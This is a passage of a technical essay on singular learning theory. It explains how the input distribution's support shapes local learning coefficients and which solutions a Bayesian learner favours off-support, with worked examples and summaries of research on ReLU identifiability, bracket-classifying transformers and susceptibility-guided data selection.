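Collecting terms gives f = p₁A(x,w) + p₃B(x,w), where A is close to x and B is close to −x³/3 when b₁ and b₂ are small. K is then a quadratic expression in p₁ and p₃ whose matrix contains the averages of A², AB and B² over the inputs. Since x and x³ are not proportional on any interval, this matrix is positive definite, and by the earlier argument K has the same λ as p₁² + p₃².

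The smallest LLC occurs where b₁ and b₂ are both zero. If a₁ and a₂ differ in size there, one combination of the b's enters K as a square and another as a sixth power. They contribute 1/2 and 1/6 to λ, so λ = 2/3 for every bounded support that contains an interval.

*Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) bounds the LLC of such networks with a rule that counts linearly independent functions of the input. Each function has a degree, which is the lowest power of the input-side weights in its coefficient. The total degree of the counted functions can't exceed the number of redundant input-side weights, and the count can't exceed the number of redundant output weights. If the true function is zero, the largest possible count, fractions included, is an upper bound on 2λ.

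In the example, the network is a₁ tanh(b₁x) + a₂ tanh(b₂x), and the bound comes from counting the powers x, x³, x⁵ and so on. Each power uses up its degree from a total of 2, and at most 2 powers can be counted. Counting x uses 1, and the remaining 1 covers a third of x³. The count is therefore 4/3, and λ is at most half of that, or 2/3. For networks with a single input, the bound equals the exact values already known. The input distribution affects the bound only through which of these powers are linearly independent on the inputs. If x takes only the values −1 and 1, then x³ = x, so only one power can be counted. K is then ½(a₁ tanh b₁ + a₂ tanh b₂)², and λ = 1/2.

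The same steps work for any network that is analytic in x and w together. Watanabe's theory relies on the fact that, near a given parameter, every ideal of analytic functions has finitely many generators. If we choose as few generators as possible near a true parameter, their multipliers at that parameter, the counterparts of A and B, are linearly independent functions of x on the whole domain. By the identity theorem, they are also independent on every open set. The moment matrix is therefore positive definite for every support that contains an open set, so λ and all the LLCs are the same for all such supports.

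Besides the theory's usual assumptions, this conclusion requires that the problem be realisable with the same true function on every support and that the prior be the same throughout. The inputs must also be bounded, or at least have thin enough tails. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) states this last requirement precisely in its account of Watanabe's theorem. The log density ratio, viewed as a map from each w to a function of the data, must be analytic, where the size of those functions is measured by averaging a power of them over the true distribution. Watanabe's theorem needs analyticity only in w, but comparing different supports also requires analyticity in x.

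### A ReLU unit that never switches on

ReLU is not analytic at zero. Take a single unit with a slope a and a threshold b,

f(x;a,b) = a·ReLU(x − b)

and let the true function be zero. The prior is uniform, with a between −1 and 1 and b between 0 and 2.

Suppose first that x is uniform on [0,1]. A unit whose threshold is 1 or more never switches on for these inputs, so it fits perfectly whatever its slope. Such units make up half the prior, so the volume v(ε) never falls below 1/2 and its exponent is λ = 0. At x = 2, these units output a(2 − b), which can be anything from −1 to 1.

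If x is instead uniform on [0,3], then K = a²(3 − b)³/18, which is at least a²/18 because b is at most 2. Only parameters with a = 0 fit perfectly, and the volume of parameters with K < ε shrinks like √ε, so λ = 1/2. With inputs on [0,2], λ lies in between.

| Training inputs | Perfect fits | λ | Share of prior with K ≤ 0.0001 | Outputs at x = 3 among perfect fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0,1] | a = 0, or b ≥ 1 | 0 | 60% | −2 to 2 |
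| [0,2] | a = 0, or b = 2 | 1/3 | 13% | −1 to 1 |
| [0,3] | a = 0 | 1/2 | 1.8% | 0 |

The exponents increase as the support grows, as monotonicity requires. We have to calculate them directly from the volumes because Watanabe's theorems, which assume that K is analytic, do not apply to this model. On [0,1], K is a²·max(0, 1 − b)³/6, which is not analytic at b = 1. If an analytic K is zero on half of a connected parameter set, it is zero on all of it.

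More data from [0,1] doesn't determine the output at x = 2. As n grows, the posterior approaches a uniform distribution over slopes from −1 to 1 and thresholds from 1 to 2, so the standard deviation of the output at x = 2 approaches 1/3 rather than 0.

### Which ReLU parameters compute the same function

Mathematicians have studied this question mostly for inputs that range over the whole space. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks*, answers it for networks with one hidden layer. Some of the symmetries are obvious, such as reordering the units, or scaling a unit's output weight up and its other weights down. Only one further kind exists, and it comes from the identity ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z. For example,

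ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2) + ReLU(−x₁ − 1) + ReLU(−x₂ − 1) − 6

is the same function as

ReLU(2 − x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + 1) + ReLU(x₂ + 1) − 10

All three units have reversed direction, but the network's output is unchanged because their weight vectors add up to zero. The reversal therefore changes the sum of the units' outputs only by a constant, which the new bias cancels.

For deeper networks, Grillo and Montúfar prove in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026) that every architecture whose input and hidden layers have width at least two has an open set of parameters that can be recovered from the function, up to reordering and rescaling neurons. They also construct an open set of networks with further redundancy, even though no smaller sub-architecture computes the same functions. All these symmetries preserve the output on every input, so none can make two networks differ outside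 the support.

More parameter settings compute the same function when inputs are limited to a bounded domain. Zhang and Bölcskei (2026), in *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic*, characterise exactly which settings do so, for non-degenerate networks of any depth on any closed box. They translate each network into a formula of a logic whose truth values run from 0 to 1. Two networks agree on the box exactly when a finite number of steps, each using an axiom of the logic, turns one formula into the other. No efficient general procedure for finding these steps is known yet.

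The axioms hold for values between 0 and 1, so they imply nothing about inputs outside that range. For example, one axiom amounts to min(1, x) = x, which is false at x = 2.

Non-degeneracy requires, among other things, that every hidden unit be on for some inputs and off for others, which excludes the units with b ≥ 1 in the example above. For networks with one hidden layer, a condition of this kind ensures that two networks that agree on the support agree everywhere. If the support contains an open set crossed by the switching boundary of every unit in both networks, and the networks agree on that set, then their difference has no kink at any boundary. The difference is therefore a linear function plus a constant, and because it is zero on an open set, it is zero everywhere. Two one-hidden-layer ReLU networks can thus agree on the support and differ elsewhere only if some units switch at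 the edge of the support or outside it.

A second hidden layer brings the freedom back, because one unit can then switch at several places. Compare these two networks on [0,1]:

f₁(x) = ReLU(x − ½) − 2·ReLU(x − ¾)

f₂(x) = ReLU( ReLU(x − ¼) − ¼ − 2·ReLU(x − ¾) )

Both f₁ and f₂ are zero up to x = ½, rise to ¼ at x = ¾, and fall back to zero at x = 1. Every hidden unit in both networks is on for part of the interval and off for another part. The outer unit of f₂ switches on at ½ and off at 1, so beyond the interval f₂ stays at zero while f₁ keeps falling. At x = 2, f₁ is −1 and f₂ is 0.

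### Finite and thin supports

The identity theorem requires an open set, and many kinds of input do not contain one. A language model may be analytic in its token embeddings, but a finite vocabulary has only finitely many of them. Grid-world states and the bracket strings in the next section's experiment are also isolated points.

Analytic networks can then disagree outside the support. The network tanh(x) − 0.79·tanh(2x) is zero to three decimal places at x = 1 and about 0.2 at x = 3. Replacing 0.79 with the exact ratio tanh(1)/tanh(2) makes the network exactly zero at x = 1, so it belongs to W0 when the true function is zero and x = 1 is the only input.

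The theory still applies to such supports because K remains analytic in w. *Programs as Singularities* (2025) applies the theory to program synthesis. It uses an input distribution on finitely many strings and defines the LLC of a Turing machine relative to that distribution. Two machines that solve the same problem on those strings may give different outputs on other strings.

Zhang and Bölcskei also treat finite grids, in which each input coordinate is a multiple of 1/k. Networks that agree on a grid can still differ elsewhere in the box. With k = 1, for example, the functions x and min(1, 2x) agree at the only two inputs, 0 and 1, but at x = ½ they give ½ and 1. Zhang and Bölcskei's logic therefore needs extra axioms to connect all the networks that agree on the grid.

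The number of inputs needed to identify a network depends on the activation function. In *Finite Samples for Shallow Neural Networks*, Xia and Xu (2025) study networks with one hidden layer that no smaller network can replace. They prove that no finite set of inputs distinguishes all such ReLU networks with at least two units and two input coordinates. For example, given any finite set, every unit's switching boundary can be placed so that the unit is off at every point in the set. Changing the output weights then changes the function only at other inputs.

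If a ReLU network's units have distinct switching boundaries, Xia and Xu can construct a finite set of inputs that separates that network from all others of the same size. For m units and d input coordinates, the set has (2m + 2)·m·d points, which is 2,200 for ten units and ten coordinates. For tanh and sigmoid networks, they prove the stronger result that a single finite set separates all networks of a given size. Their construction needs about 7.4 billion points for ten units and ten coordinates, though they say a smaller set may be enough.

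A finite support therefore doesn't guarantee that networks can agree on every training input and differ elsewhere. In the two-unit tanh example, the inputs 1 and 2 together give λ = 2/3, the same as a whole interval, because the two resulting equations generate the same ideal as p₁ and p₃. More generally, for any analytic model with a closed and bounded parameter set, some finite set of inputs is as restrictive as the whole domain. Whether networks can differ elsewhere depends on whether the possible inputs include such a set.

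*Functional Dimension of Feedforward ReLU Neural Networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and colleagues, 2022) defines the batch functional dimension of a ReLU network's parameter setting as the number of independent ways in which small changes to it can alter the outputs on a given finite set of inputs. This is at most the number of inputs times the number of outputs per input, so when the set is small and the network is large, the parameters can change in many directions without changing the outputs on that set.

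The number of degrees of freedom also varies across parameter space, even when the inputs range over the whole real line. In a network with seven parameters, Grigsby and colleagues find one region where the function has five degrees of freedom and another where it has two because part of the network has no effect.

*On Functional Dimension and Persistent Pseudodimension* (Grigsby and Lindsey, 2024) describes how, near almost every parameter, the parameter space splits into directions that change the outputs on the finite set and directions that do not. If the support is exactly this set and the true parameter is typical in this sense, K is quadratic in the first kind of direction and constant in the second, so the LLC is half the batch functional dimension. Trained networks may well end up near the exceptional parameters, where this formula can fail.

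One of their examples is again a network with seven parameters, which computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1) and is trained on the inputs −1, ½ and 1½. The batch functional dimension is 3, so the LLC is 3/2. If the inputs instead cover an interval with both bends inside it, the two bends, two slopes and the overall offset all affect K, and the LLC is 5/2. The three points leave four parameter directions free. Two of these only rescale units, and the other two change the function between or beyond the points. For instance, ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(x − 1¼) matches the original function at all three inputs but equals 6½ instead of 5 at x = 3.

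An infinite support can also be too thin to determine an analytic function elsewhere. Images, for example, may lie on or near a thin surface in the space of pixel values. If they lie exactly on a surface described by an analytic equation h(x) = 0, then for any analytic f, the function f + h is also analytic and agrees with f on every training image. The two signals in the corridor are an example, with h(x) = x₁ − x₂. Whether f and f + h can both belong to W0 depends on whether the architecture can compute both.

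### Agreement that is close but not exact

Adding a little noise to inputs on a thin surface gives them a support with an open interior, and exact agreement on that support determines an analytic network's function everywhere. But departing from the truth off the original surface can still increase the loss only slightly. The linear model f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ had λ = 1/2 when the two inputs were always equal. If x₂ = x₁ + ηz, where z is independent noise of variance 1, then λ is 1 for every positive η, however small. With η = 0.001, moving one unit of weight from x₁ to x₂ raises K by only 5 × 10⁻⁷, so it takes around two million examples for the data to provide noticeable evidence against that change.

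Two functions can agree closely at every point of an interval and still differ enormously outside it. The Chebyshev polynomial of degree 10 stays between −1 and 1 for every x in [−1,1], but reaches 262,087 at x = 2. This is the largest value at x = 2 for any polynomial of degree 10 or less that stays within the same limits on [−1,1]. For degrees 1, 2 and 5, the maximum values are 2, 7 and 362, so lower-degree polynomials can diverge much less.

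Suppose the model is a general polynomial of degree 10, the true function is zero, and the inputs are uniform on [−1,1]. The degree-10 Chebyshev polynomial divided by 262,087, its value at x = 2, is wrong by 1 at that point, but its excess loss K is only about 3.6 × 10⁻¹². As a rough rule, n examples cannot detect an excess loss well below 1/n, so ruling out this function takes about 275 billion examples.

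The coefficient λ doesn't measure this difficulty. For this model it is 11/2, half the number of polynomial coefficients, whether the inputs are uniform on [−1,1] or on [−1,2]. Extending the interval changes only the constant c in the volume formula, dividing it by 1.5⁵⁵, or about 4.8 billion.

The threshold unit behaves similarly if we replace ReLU(x − b) with the smooth function GELU(10(x − b))/10. The identity theorem now applies, so only a = 0 fits perfectly on [0,1], and λ rises from 0 to 1/2. But a unit with a = 1 and b = 1½ has K of about 10⁻¹⁶ on [0,1], even though its output at x = 2 is ½. The data would not noticeably favour a = 0 over that unit until n reached about 10¹⁶.

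## Why solutions that agree in training can have different local coefficients

The LLC is defined at a single parameter, and two parameters that fit the training distribution perfectly can have different LLCs even though their functions agree on its support. λ cannot be used to rank them, because both solve the same learning problem and that problem has a single λ. With enough data, a Bayesian learner favours the parameter with the lower LLC, and this choice can also determine how the learner behaves on inputs that never occur in training.

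The LLC does not always distinguish between solutions. In the corridor example, it was 1/2 at every true parameter, and the prior determined how the posterior weight was split between "go right" and "go to the coin". In a slightly different model, the LLCs do differ.

### A plane and a line

Take a network with three inputs and three parameters:

f = ab·x₁ + ac·x₂ + a·x₃

The true function is zero. In training, x₁ and x₂ vary independently with mean 0 and mean square 1, while x₃ is always 0. The last term therefore never contributes to the loss, and

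K = ½a²(b² + c²)

This is zero on the plane a = 0 and on the line b = c = 0. Near a typical point of the plane, only a affects K, and it does so quadratically, so the LLC is 1/2. Near a point of the line with a ≠ 0, b and c both affect K quadratically, so the LLC is 1. At the origin, where the line crosses the plane, the LLC is again 1/2. The λ of the whole problem is the smallest of these values, 1/2.

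| True parameters | LLC | Output on training inputs | Output at x₁ = x₂ = 0, x₃ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| plane, a = 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| line, b = c = 0, a ≠ 0 | 1 | 0 | a |

We can work out how the posterior divides its weight. Let the prior be uniform, with a, b and c each between −1 and 1, and replace the log-likelihood ratio of each parameter with its average, −nK(w). (Noise in the data multiplies the weights below by random factors that do not grow with n.) For the weight near the line, fix a and integrate exp(−nK) over b and c, which gives 2π/(na²). Integrating again over all a of size greater than 1/2 gives

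weight near the line ≈ 12.6/n

For the weight near the plane, fix b and c and integrate over a, which gives √(2π/n)/√(b² + c²). Integrating this over the square of possible b and c gives

weight near the plane ≈ 17.7/√n

The odds in favour of the plane are therefore about 1.4√n. The free energy formula gives the same √n growth, because an LLC difference of 1/2 multiplies the odds by n^(1/2). The local formula that Lau and colleagues use requires that no equally good parameter in the region has a lower LLC, and the cut at |a| = 1/2 meets this condition by keeping the plane out of the line's region. Moving the cut changes the constant 1.4 but not the √n growth.

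The prior probability that |a| exceeds 1/2 is 50 per cent. The posterior probability falls to 7.7 per cent at n = 100, 0.7 per cent at n = 10,000 and 0.07 per cent at n = 1,000,000. The network outputs exactly a when x₃ = 1 and the other inputs are 0, so as n grows, the posterior for that output concentrates near zero, even though no training example has a nonzero x₃. More data of the same kind did not have this effect in the corridor.

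### What makes the coefficients differ

On the training inputs, the network depends on its weights only through the products ab and ac. At a point on the line, small changes in b and c move the two products independently. At a point on the plane, only a change in a moves them, always in the fixed ratio b to c. So the outputs can change in two independent ways near the line but, to first order, in only one way near the plane.

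On a finite support, the LLC at a typical true parameter is half the batch functional dimension. If small weight changes at two such solutions can move all M of the network's output numbers on the support independently, both solutions have an LLC of M/2, even if they behave differently on other inputs. A solution can have a lower LLC only if small weight changes there cannot move all M numbers independently.

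Lžičař (2026), in *Same Function, Different Mechanism*, trained small tanh networks to add two numbers modulo p, with labels softened slightly so that the correct probabilities were below 1. There are p² pairs of numbers, and the probabilities for each pair have p − 1 degrees of freedom, so there can be at most p²(p − 1) independent directions. The measured number equalled this maximum in every trained network, which is 100 for p = 5, 294 for p = 7 and 1,210 for p = 11. Randomly initialised networks with p = 5 and p = 7 also had the maximum number, so the count can't be used to infer what the networks had learned.

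The LLC also depends on which weight changes the model allows. If a single shared rule must produce the answers for all pairs, only p − 1 independent changes remain. At p = 7, this gives an LLC of 3, compared with 147 for a lookup table that stores each pair separately, although both give identical predictions. Lžičař stresses that this compares two model families, not two points in one network. The shared rule also has an LLC of 147 in the larger family, where every table entry can vary. The plane and the line can be compared directly because both belong to one model with one prior.

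### The ranking and the wanted behaviour

The posterior in the example leans towards networks that ignore x₃. Whether that is a good thing depends on what we want from the network when x₃ is not zero, and the training problem contains no information about that. To see this, change only the last term:

f = ab·x₁ + ac·x₂ + (1 − 2a)·x₃

In training x₃ is 0, so K is the same function as before, and W₀, the LLCs and the posterior are also exactly the same. But the networks on the favoured plane now compute x₃, and the network that outputs zero on every input lies on the line, at a = 1/2, with an LLC of 1. With the same training data, the posterior therefore now favours the opposite behaviour off the support.

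We could attach any function of a, b and c to x₃ in this way. The LLC ranks solutions by how their outputs on the support respond to changes in the weights. The selected solution's behaviour off the support follows from how the architecture links it to behaviour on the support. Levine makes the same point about learning in general, that the theory does not imply that the selected solution follows the intended behaviour instead of a shortcut that matches it only in training.

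If an architecture uses the same weights for familiar and unfamiliar inputs, a solution with few independent parts in training may also have few on other inputs. That would depend on the architecture, and someone would have to establish it separately.

The LLC can also differ between parameters that compute the same function. The network f = ab²x is zero for every x when a = 0 or b = 0. Its K is proportional to a²b⁴, so the LLC is 1/2 on the line a = 0 and 1/4 on the line b = 0, away from the point where they cross. To compare two functions by posterior weight, we use the smallest LLC among the parameters that compute each function, but training may end at a parameter with a larger LLC.

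Solutions that agree in training can have different local learning coefficients (LLCs) because their internal designs differ. *Programs as Singularities* shows that if a Turing machine corrects errors as it runs, many low-order terms of its loss vanish, which puts an upper bound on its LLC. A machine without error correction may give the same outputs but be more sensitive to small errors in its code.

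Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, looked for a preference of this kind in grokking, where a network fits its training set early but starts to get held-out examples right only much later. They trained networks with one hidden layer of squaring units on addition modulo p. They define the loss on the fixed training set, so the held-out pairs are off its support, and both the early memorising solution and the later generalising one fit the training set almost perfectly. With p = 53, 1,024 hidden units and 100 random seeds, the average LLC estimate rose to a peak and then fell as held-out accuracy climbed, while training accuracy hardly changed. The estimate kept falling after both accuracies had levelled off, so networks that classify equally well had different estimates.

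Cullen and colleagues interpret training as moving from a region with a higher LLC to one with a lower LLC. The estimates are consistent with this, but their formulas do not establish which solution has the lower LLC. At these settings, the formulas give an LLC between about 2,800 and 27,100 for the memorising solution, and about 80,900 for a generalising solution that makes full use of all its hidden units. These values are not directly comparable, because the memorising calculation freezes the hidden layer and so leaves out its weights. They also note that the generalising value would be lower if the network used fewer distinct units. By their formula, it would have to use fewer than 344 of the 1,024 units to fall below even the upper value for memorising.

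### Two rules for classifying brackets

A cleaner test needs two known rules that agree on every possible training input. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, built one from strings of brackets. They trained small transformers, the type of network that language models use, to label each string true or false. Two rules fit the labels:

- Equal-Count accepts a string if it has as many opening as closing brackets.
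- Nested accepts it only if, in addition, no point in the string has more closing than opening brackets before it.

Both rules accept `(())` and reject `(()(`. They disagree only on strings that have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but do not nest properly, such as `())(`. Li and colleagues left all such strings out of training. At length 40, these strings make up 20 of every 21 strings with equal numbers of each bracket.

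The strings had even lengths of up to 40. The training set contained 200,000 distinct strings, half satisfying both rules and half satisfying neither, and each network trained on the full set five times. The test used 1,000 of the excluded strings. Li and colleagues scored the answers by the Nested rule, so a network that follows Nested gets 100 per cent and one that follows Equal-Count gets 0.

They trained 270 networks, varying the depth from one to three layers, the number of attention heads per layer, the weight decay (a penalty on large weights), the random starting weights and the order of the data. All reached at least 99 per cent accuracy on new strings of the training kind. On the excluded strings, 66 networks scored exactly 0, and 61 of these had a single layer. Another 28 scored at least 90 per cent, all with two or three layers. Only three networks rejected every excluded string.

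Eighteen single-layer networks, all trained without weight decay, followed neither of the two intended rules on the excluded strings. They accepted strings that began with an opening bracket and rejected the rest, which gave them about 55 per cent on the test. They could not have been using that rule on the training strings, because it gets half of the false ones wrong. A network may thus behave one way on the support and more crudely off it, and a list of the tidy rules that fit the training data may not include its actual behaviour.

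Weight decay favoured the Equal-Count rule in networks with one or three layers and the Nested rule in networks with two. Li and colleagues conclude that the simplest rule depends on the network's settings. The experiment did not involve LLCs, but their conclusion agrees with singular learning theory, which defines complexity only for a rule together with a model.

### Choosing strings by susceptibility

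Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, asked whether they could control which rule the networks learn without showing them any excluded strings. They proposed changing the mix of training strings to raise the unwanted rule's LLC relative to the wanted rule's. If both rules fit equally well, the posterior should then shift towards the wanted rule.

To find suitable strings they used susceptibilities, a term from physics for how strongly a system responds to a small outside push. Here the system is the posterior and the push is a change in the data. Suppose that a small share h of the training data moves to one string x. The expected loss L(w) becomes (1 − h)L(w) + hℓₓ(w), where ℓₓ(w) is the loss on that string alone. For any fixed function A(w), differentiating its posterior average at h = 0 gives

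(1/nβ) · d⟨A⟩/dh = −Cov(A, ℓₓ − L)

The average in angle brackets and the covariance are both taken over the posterior flattened by β. Wang and Murfet take A to be L(w) − L(w\*) near a trained network w\*, because nβ times its average is the LLC estimate. They can compute the right-hand side without retraining, by sampling weights around w\*, as for an LLC estimate, and recording the loss on each string as they sample. A positive susceptibility means that more weight on x should raise the average of A.

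With one row of susceptibilities for Nested and one for Equal-Count, they look for the smallest change in the data that lowers the first average and raises the second by the same small amount. To favour Nested, the answer is to give each string extra weight in proportion to the gap

χₓ(Equal-Count) − χₓ(Nested)

They derive this for rows that have equal length and are uncorrelated, but equal length is enough. This follows from setting the two lengths equal in their general formula for the weights. If the lengths differ, the two susceptibilities need different multipliers.

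The same approach had worked on the "induction heads" in a language model with 3 million parameters. These heads copy whatever followed the previous occurrence of the current word. Wang and Murfet used susceptibilities to find the words most closely tied to them. Setting the training weight of those words to zero almost entirely prevented the heads from forming, and raising it made them form earlier.

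For the brackets, they used 30 of Li and colleagues' networks, with two or three layers, and measured susceptibilities on 1,024 training strings. The three networks with the highest accuracy on excluded strings (about 91 per cent each) represented Nested, and the three with the lowest (11, 0.1 and 0 per cent) represented Equal-Count.

"Almost nested" strings, such as `(())))`, are properly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end, and they had high susceptibilities in the Nested networks. "Almost equal" strings, such as `)))(()`, had high susceptibilities in the Equal-Count networks. They have two more brackets of one kind than the other, and closing brackets are ahead for at least as much of the string as opening ones. Choosing this second type involved some judgement. Both rules accept the most extreme strings at that end of the scale, but Wang and Murfet could see no clear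 pattern in those, so they used the false strings that came close behind.

Both types of string are false under both rules and could already occur in training. Wang and Murfet generated more of them and made two new datasets:

| Dataset | Original false strings removed | Strings added |
|---|---|---|
| Almost Nested | 36,600 | two copies each of 18,300 "almost nested" strings |
| Almost Equal | 67,100 | four copies each of 19,000 "almost equal" strings |

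The additions to the Almost Nested set balance the removals, but the Almost Equal set gains 76,000 strings (four copies of 19,000), 8,900 more than it loses.

### LLC estimates on the three datasets

Before retraining anything, Wang and Murfet estimated the LLCs of 15 of the three-layer networks on the original data and both new datasets. They expected the Almost Nested data to raise the LLC of Nested networks and the Almost Equal data to raise that of Equal-Count networks.

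The first prediction held. On the Almost Nested data, the estimates rose substantially for networks with high accuracy on excluded strings and hardly changed for those with low accuracy.

The second prediction failed. On the Almost Equal data, the estimates fell for all the networks instead of rising for the Equal-Count ones, and fell much further for the Nested ones. Wang and Murfet comment that they had meant to make the strings hard for Equal-Count but had made them easy for Nested. The posterior odds depend on the difference between the estimates for the two rules, which still moved in favour of Nested, though for a reason they had not predicted.

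They suggest that the changes were too large for a calculation that assumes tiny ones. That is plausible, since the new strings made up more than a third of the Almost Equal set. The method also has a mismatch that would remain even for tiny changes. The susceptibility tracks the average rise in the *old* loss, because A stays fixed while the data change, whereas the LLC estimate on the new data uses the *new* loss.

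A model with one weight shows the difference. Let the expected loss be ½w², and let one string have the loss (3/2)w², three times the average. If the new data is 10 per cent this string and 90 per cent old data, the loss becomes 0.6w² and the posterior narrows. With a flat prior, nβ times the average rise in the old loss drops from 0.5 to 0.42, so the susceptibility is negative. But nβ times the average rise in the new loss is still 0.5, which is the correct LLC both before and after, so neither the LLC nor its estimate changes. In a real network, the effects of the changes in the posterior and the loss need not cancel, and their sum may differ in sign from the susceptibility. Whether this happened with the "almost equal" strings is unknown.

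If the problem is realisable, the exact LLCs don't change here either, because both new datasets only change the probabilities of strings that could already occur. In that case, the estimates change because sampling probes the loss with finite precision.

### Retraining on the new datasets

Wang and Murfet then trained 100 new networks on each dataset, using ten sets of starting weights and ten data orders.

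| Training data | Change in LLC estimates | Mean accuracy on excluded strings |
|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 0.310 |
| Almost Nested | up for Nested, little change for Equal-Count | 0.004 |
| Almost Equal | down for both, much more for Nested | 0.497 |

On the original data, most networks learned Equal-Count and a smaller group learned Nested. On the Almost Nested data, all 100 learned Equal-Count. On the Almost Equal data, more networks learned Nested, but the shift was smaller. Wang and Murfet attribute the smaller shift to how common the strings already were. About 3,700 in every 100,000 random strings are "almost equal", compared with about 500 that are "almost nested", so adding more of the rarer type changes the data more.

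This is good evidence that the mix of training strings can control behaviour on strings that never occur in training, even when both rules label every training string correctly. It is weaker evidence that the LLC is the reason. Both shifts agree in direction with the changes in the LLC estimates, but Wang and Murfet call the link between the posterior and SGD a hypothesis, which they say their results further support.

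The sizes are harder to reconcile with the theory. With n = 200,000, an LLC difference of 1 multiplies the posterior odds by 200,000. The split on the original data is closer to two to one, which would correspond to an LLC difference of only about 0.06 if the two rules fitted equally well and had equal constant terms. So either the two rules have almost the same LLC on the original data, or something else offsets the difference, or the odds of SGD finding each rule differ from the posterior odds.

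A difference in fit could offset it. A network with finite weights never gives the correct label a probability of exactly 1, so two networks with perfect accuracy can still have slightly different losses. At this n, a difference of 0.00006 in average loss is enough to cancel an LLC difference of 1. Perfect accuracy for both rules does not show that their losses match that closely.

Training may move a network away from whichever rule makes more mistakes while the network is still learning it, and this more ordinary explanation would also predict the direction of both shifts. Li and colleagues found that many of the networks that follow Nested have attention heads that respond to positions where the closing brackets so far outnumber the opening ones. An "almost nested" string has such positions only in its last two places, so a network that checks nesting roughly is likely to miss them. An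 "almost equal" string usually has many, which makes nesting easy to rule out, but a network that counts brackets roughly comes close to accepting the string.

The two explanations overlap, because a rule that small weight changes easily disrupt may have a high LLC estimate and also be slow to learn. To separate them, one could build a third dataset from strings that are difficult for half-trained networks under one rule but have about equal susceptibilities for both rules. If training on it shifted the networks just as strongly, the susceptibilities would add little to what ordinary difficulty predicts.

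## Rare inputs, finite data and measured values

The exact coefficient doesn't depend on how often an input occurs, as long as it can occur. With finite data, the frequency does matter. LLC estimates are also made at finite precision, so they can change when only the input frequencies change, as they did for the bracket networks.

### One conflict in ten thousand

The corridor network computes f = a²x₁ + c·x₂, where x₁ is the wall signal and x₂ the coin signal. Suppose that the labels follow the coin and that the signals conflict on a fraction ε of the inputs. (In this section ε always means this fraction, not a loss threshold.) Write u = c − 1. The network is wrong by a² + u when the signals agree and by a² − u when they conflict, so

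K = ½(1 − ε)(a² + u)² + ½ε(a² − u)²

Completing the square in u gives

K = ½(u + (1 − 2ε)a²)² + 2ε(1 − ε)a⁴

As in the example of the plane and the line, we replace each parameter's log-likelihood ratio with its average, −nK. For any fixed a, the integral of exp(−nK) over u contributes the same factor, √(2π/n), apart from negligible edge effects. What remains is the posterior for a:

p(a | data) ∝ exp(−2nε(1 − ε)a⁴)

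If nε is far below 1, this is nearly flat, as it was when the signals never conflicted. If nε is large, a is confined to a region whose width shrinks like (nε)^(−1/4). The free energy, leaving out the nSₙ term, is then

½ log n + ¼ log(nε) + a constant

For a fixed ε, the two logarithms add up to ¾ log n plus a constant, and the coefficient 3/4 is the exact λ. The rarity of the conflicts only adds ¼ log ε to the constant. But until nε reaches about 1, the second logarithm doesn't contribute, and the free energy grows like ½ log n, as if λ were 1/2.

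A network drawn from the posterior goes right on a conflicting input when a² is above about ½. For ε = 0.0001, the integrals give:

| n | Expected conflicts, nε | Chance of going right on a conflict | Slope of free energy against log n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 27% | 0.54 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 14% | 0.70 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 0.05% | 0.75 |

With no conflicts, the chance was 29 per cent and the slope was 0.50. Real datasets vary around these figures. At n = 100,000, unlucky datasets, which have few conflicts or label noise that favours going right, raise the mean chance to about 1 per cent.

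Inputs rarer than about 1/n are effectively outside the support. Most datasets of size n don't contain them, so the posterior is much the same as if they were impossible. More common inputs affect the posterior noticeably only if their frequency times the excess loss on them exceeds about 1/n. Because the excess loss scales with the square of the disagreement, a disagreement a tenth as large needs a hundred times as many examples.

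The amount of data needed also depends on whether rare inputs share weights. Every conflict in the corridor involves the same weight a, so their frequencies add up. If there were a thousand equally common kinds of conflict, each corrected by its own weight, the network would need roughly a thousand times as much data.

In a toy task from the mathematician Dmitry Vaintrob's *The generalization phase diagram*, a program must recognise ten-letter strings that begin with certain prefixes. With an alphabet of 100 letters, a single one-letter prefix covers 1 per cent of all strings. A hundred two-letter prefixes together cover another 1 per cent, but the program has to store each of them separately. A program with limited storage therefore learns the one-letter prefix first. Vaintrob adds that with a finite dataset, a rule can't compete with memorisation if it gains less accuracy per unit of complexity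 than storing one training example does.

### Truths close to a singularity

In the corridor we kept the truth fixed and made some inputs rare. Watanabe and Amari, in *The Effect of Singularities in a Learning Machine*, kept the inputs fixed and moved the truth. Their model is

f = a(b₁e₁(x) + … + b_N e_N(x))

where the e's are fixed orthonormal functions of the input. If the true function is zero, then λ = 1/2. If it is any other function the model can compute, λ = N/2, the value for an ordinary regression with N coefficients. The exact coefficient therefore jumps as soon as the truth moves away from zero.

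Watanabe and Amari let the size of the true function shrink in proportion to 1/√n, so that its Kullback–Leibler distance from the zero function is d²/2n for some fixed d. The expected excess loss is still a constant divided by n, but the constant now varies continuously with d. It is 1/2 at d = 0, and for large d it is about

N/2 − (N − 1)(N − 3)/(2d²)

For N of 4 or more, the constant stays below N/2 at every d, so a nearby singularity improves prediction even when the truth isn't exactly on it. For N = 2, the constant exceeds N/2 once d passes about 2.8. For N = 3, it exceeds N/2 when d is between about 3.8 and 6.8.

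The corridor has the same scaling. If ε = r/n with r fixed, the posterior for a is proportional to exp(−2ra⁴), which doesn't change with n. In both problems, the singular value applies while the relevant difference in K is well below 1/n, and the other value applies once the difference is well above 1/n.

Watanabe and Amari also found that choosing between models by free energy can lead to worse predictions at this scale. For any fixed d, the zero function has the lower free energy once n is large enough, because the larger model's better fit lowers its free energy by only about d²/2, while its complexity penalty grows like ½ log n. With d = 10, the penalty overtakes the gain from better fit only at around n = e¹⁰⁰, ignoring constants.

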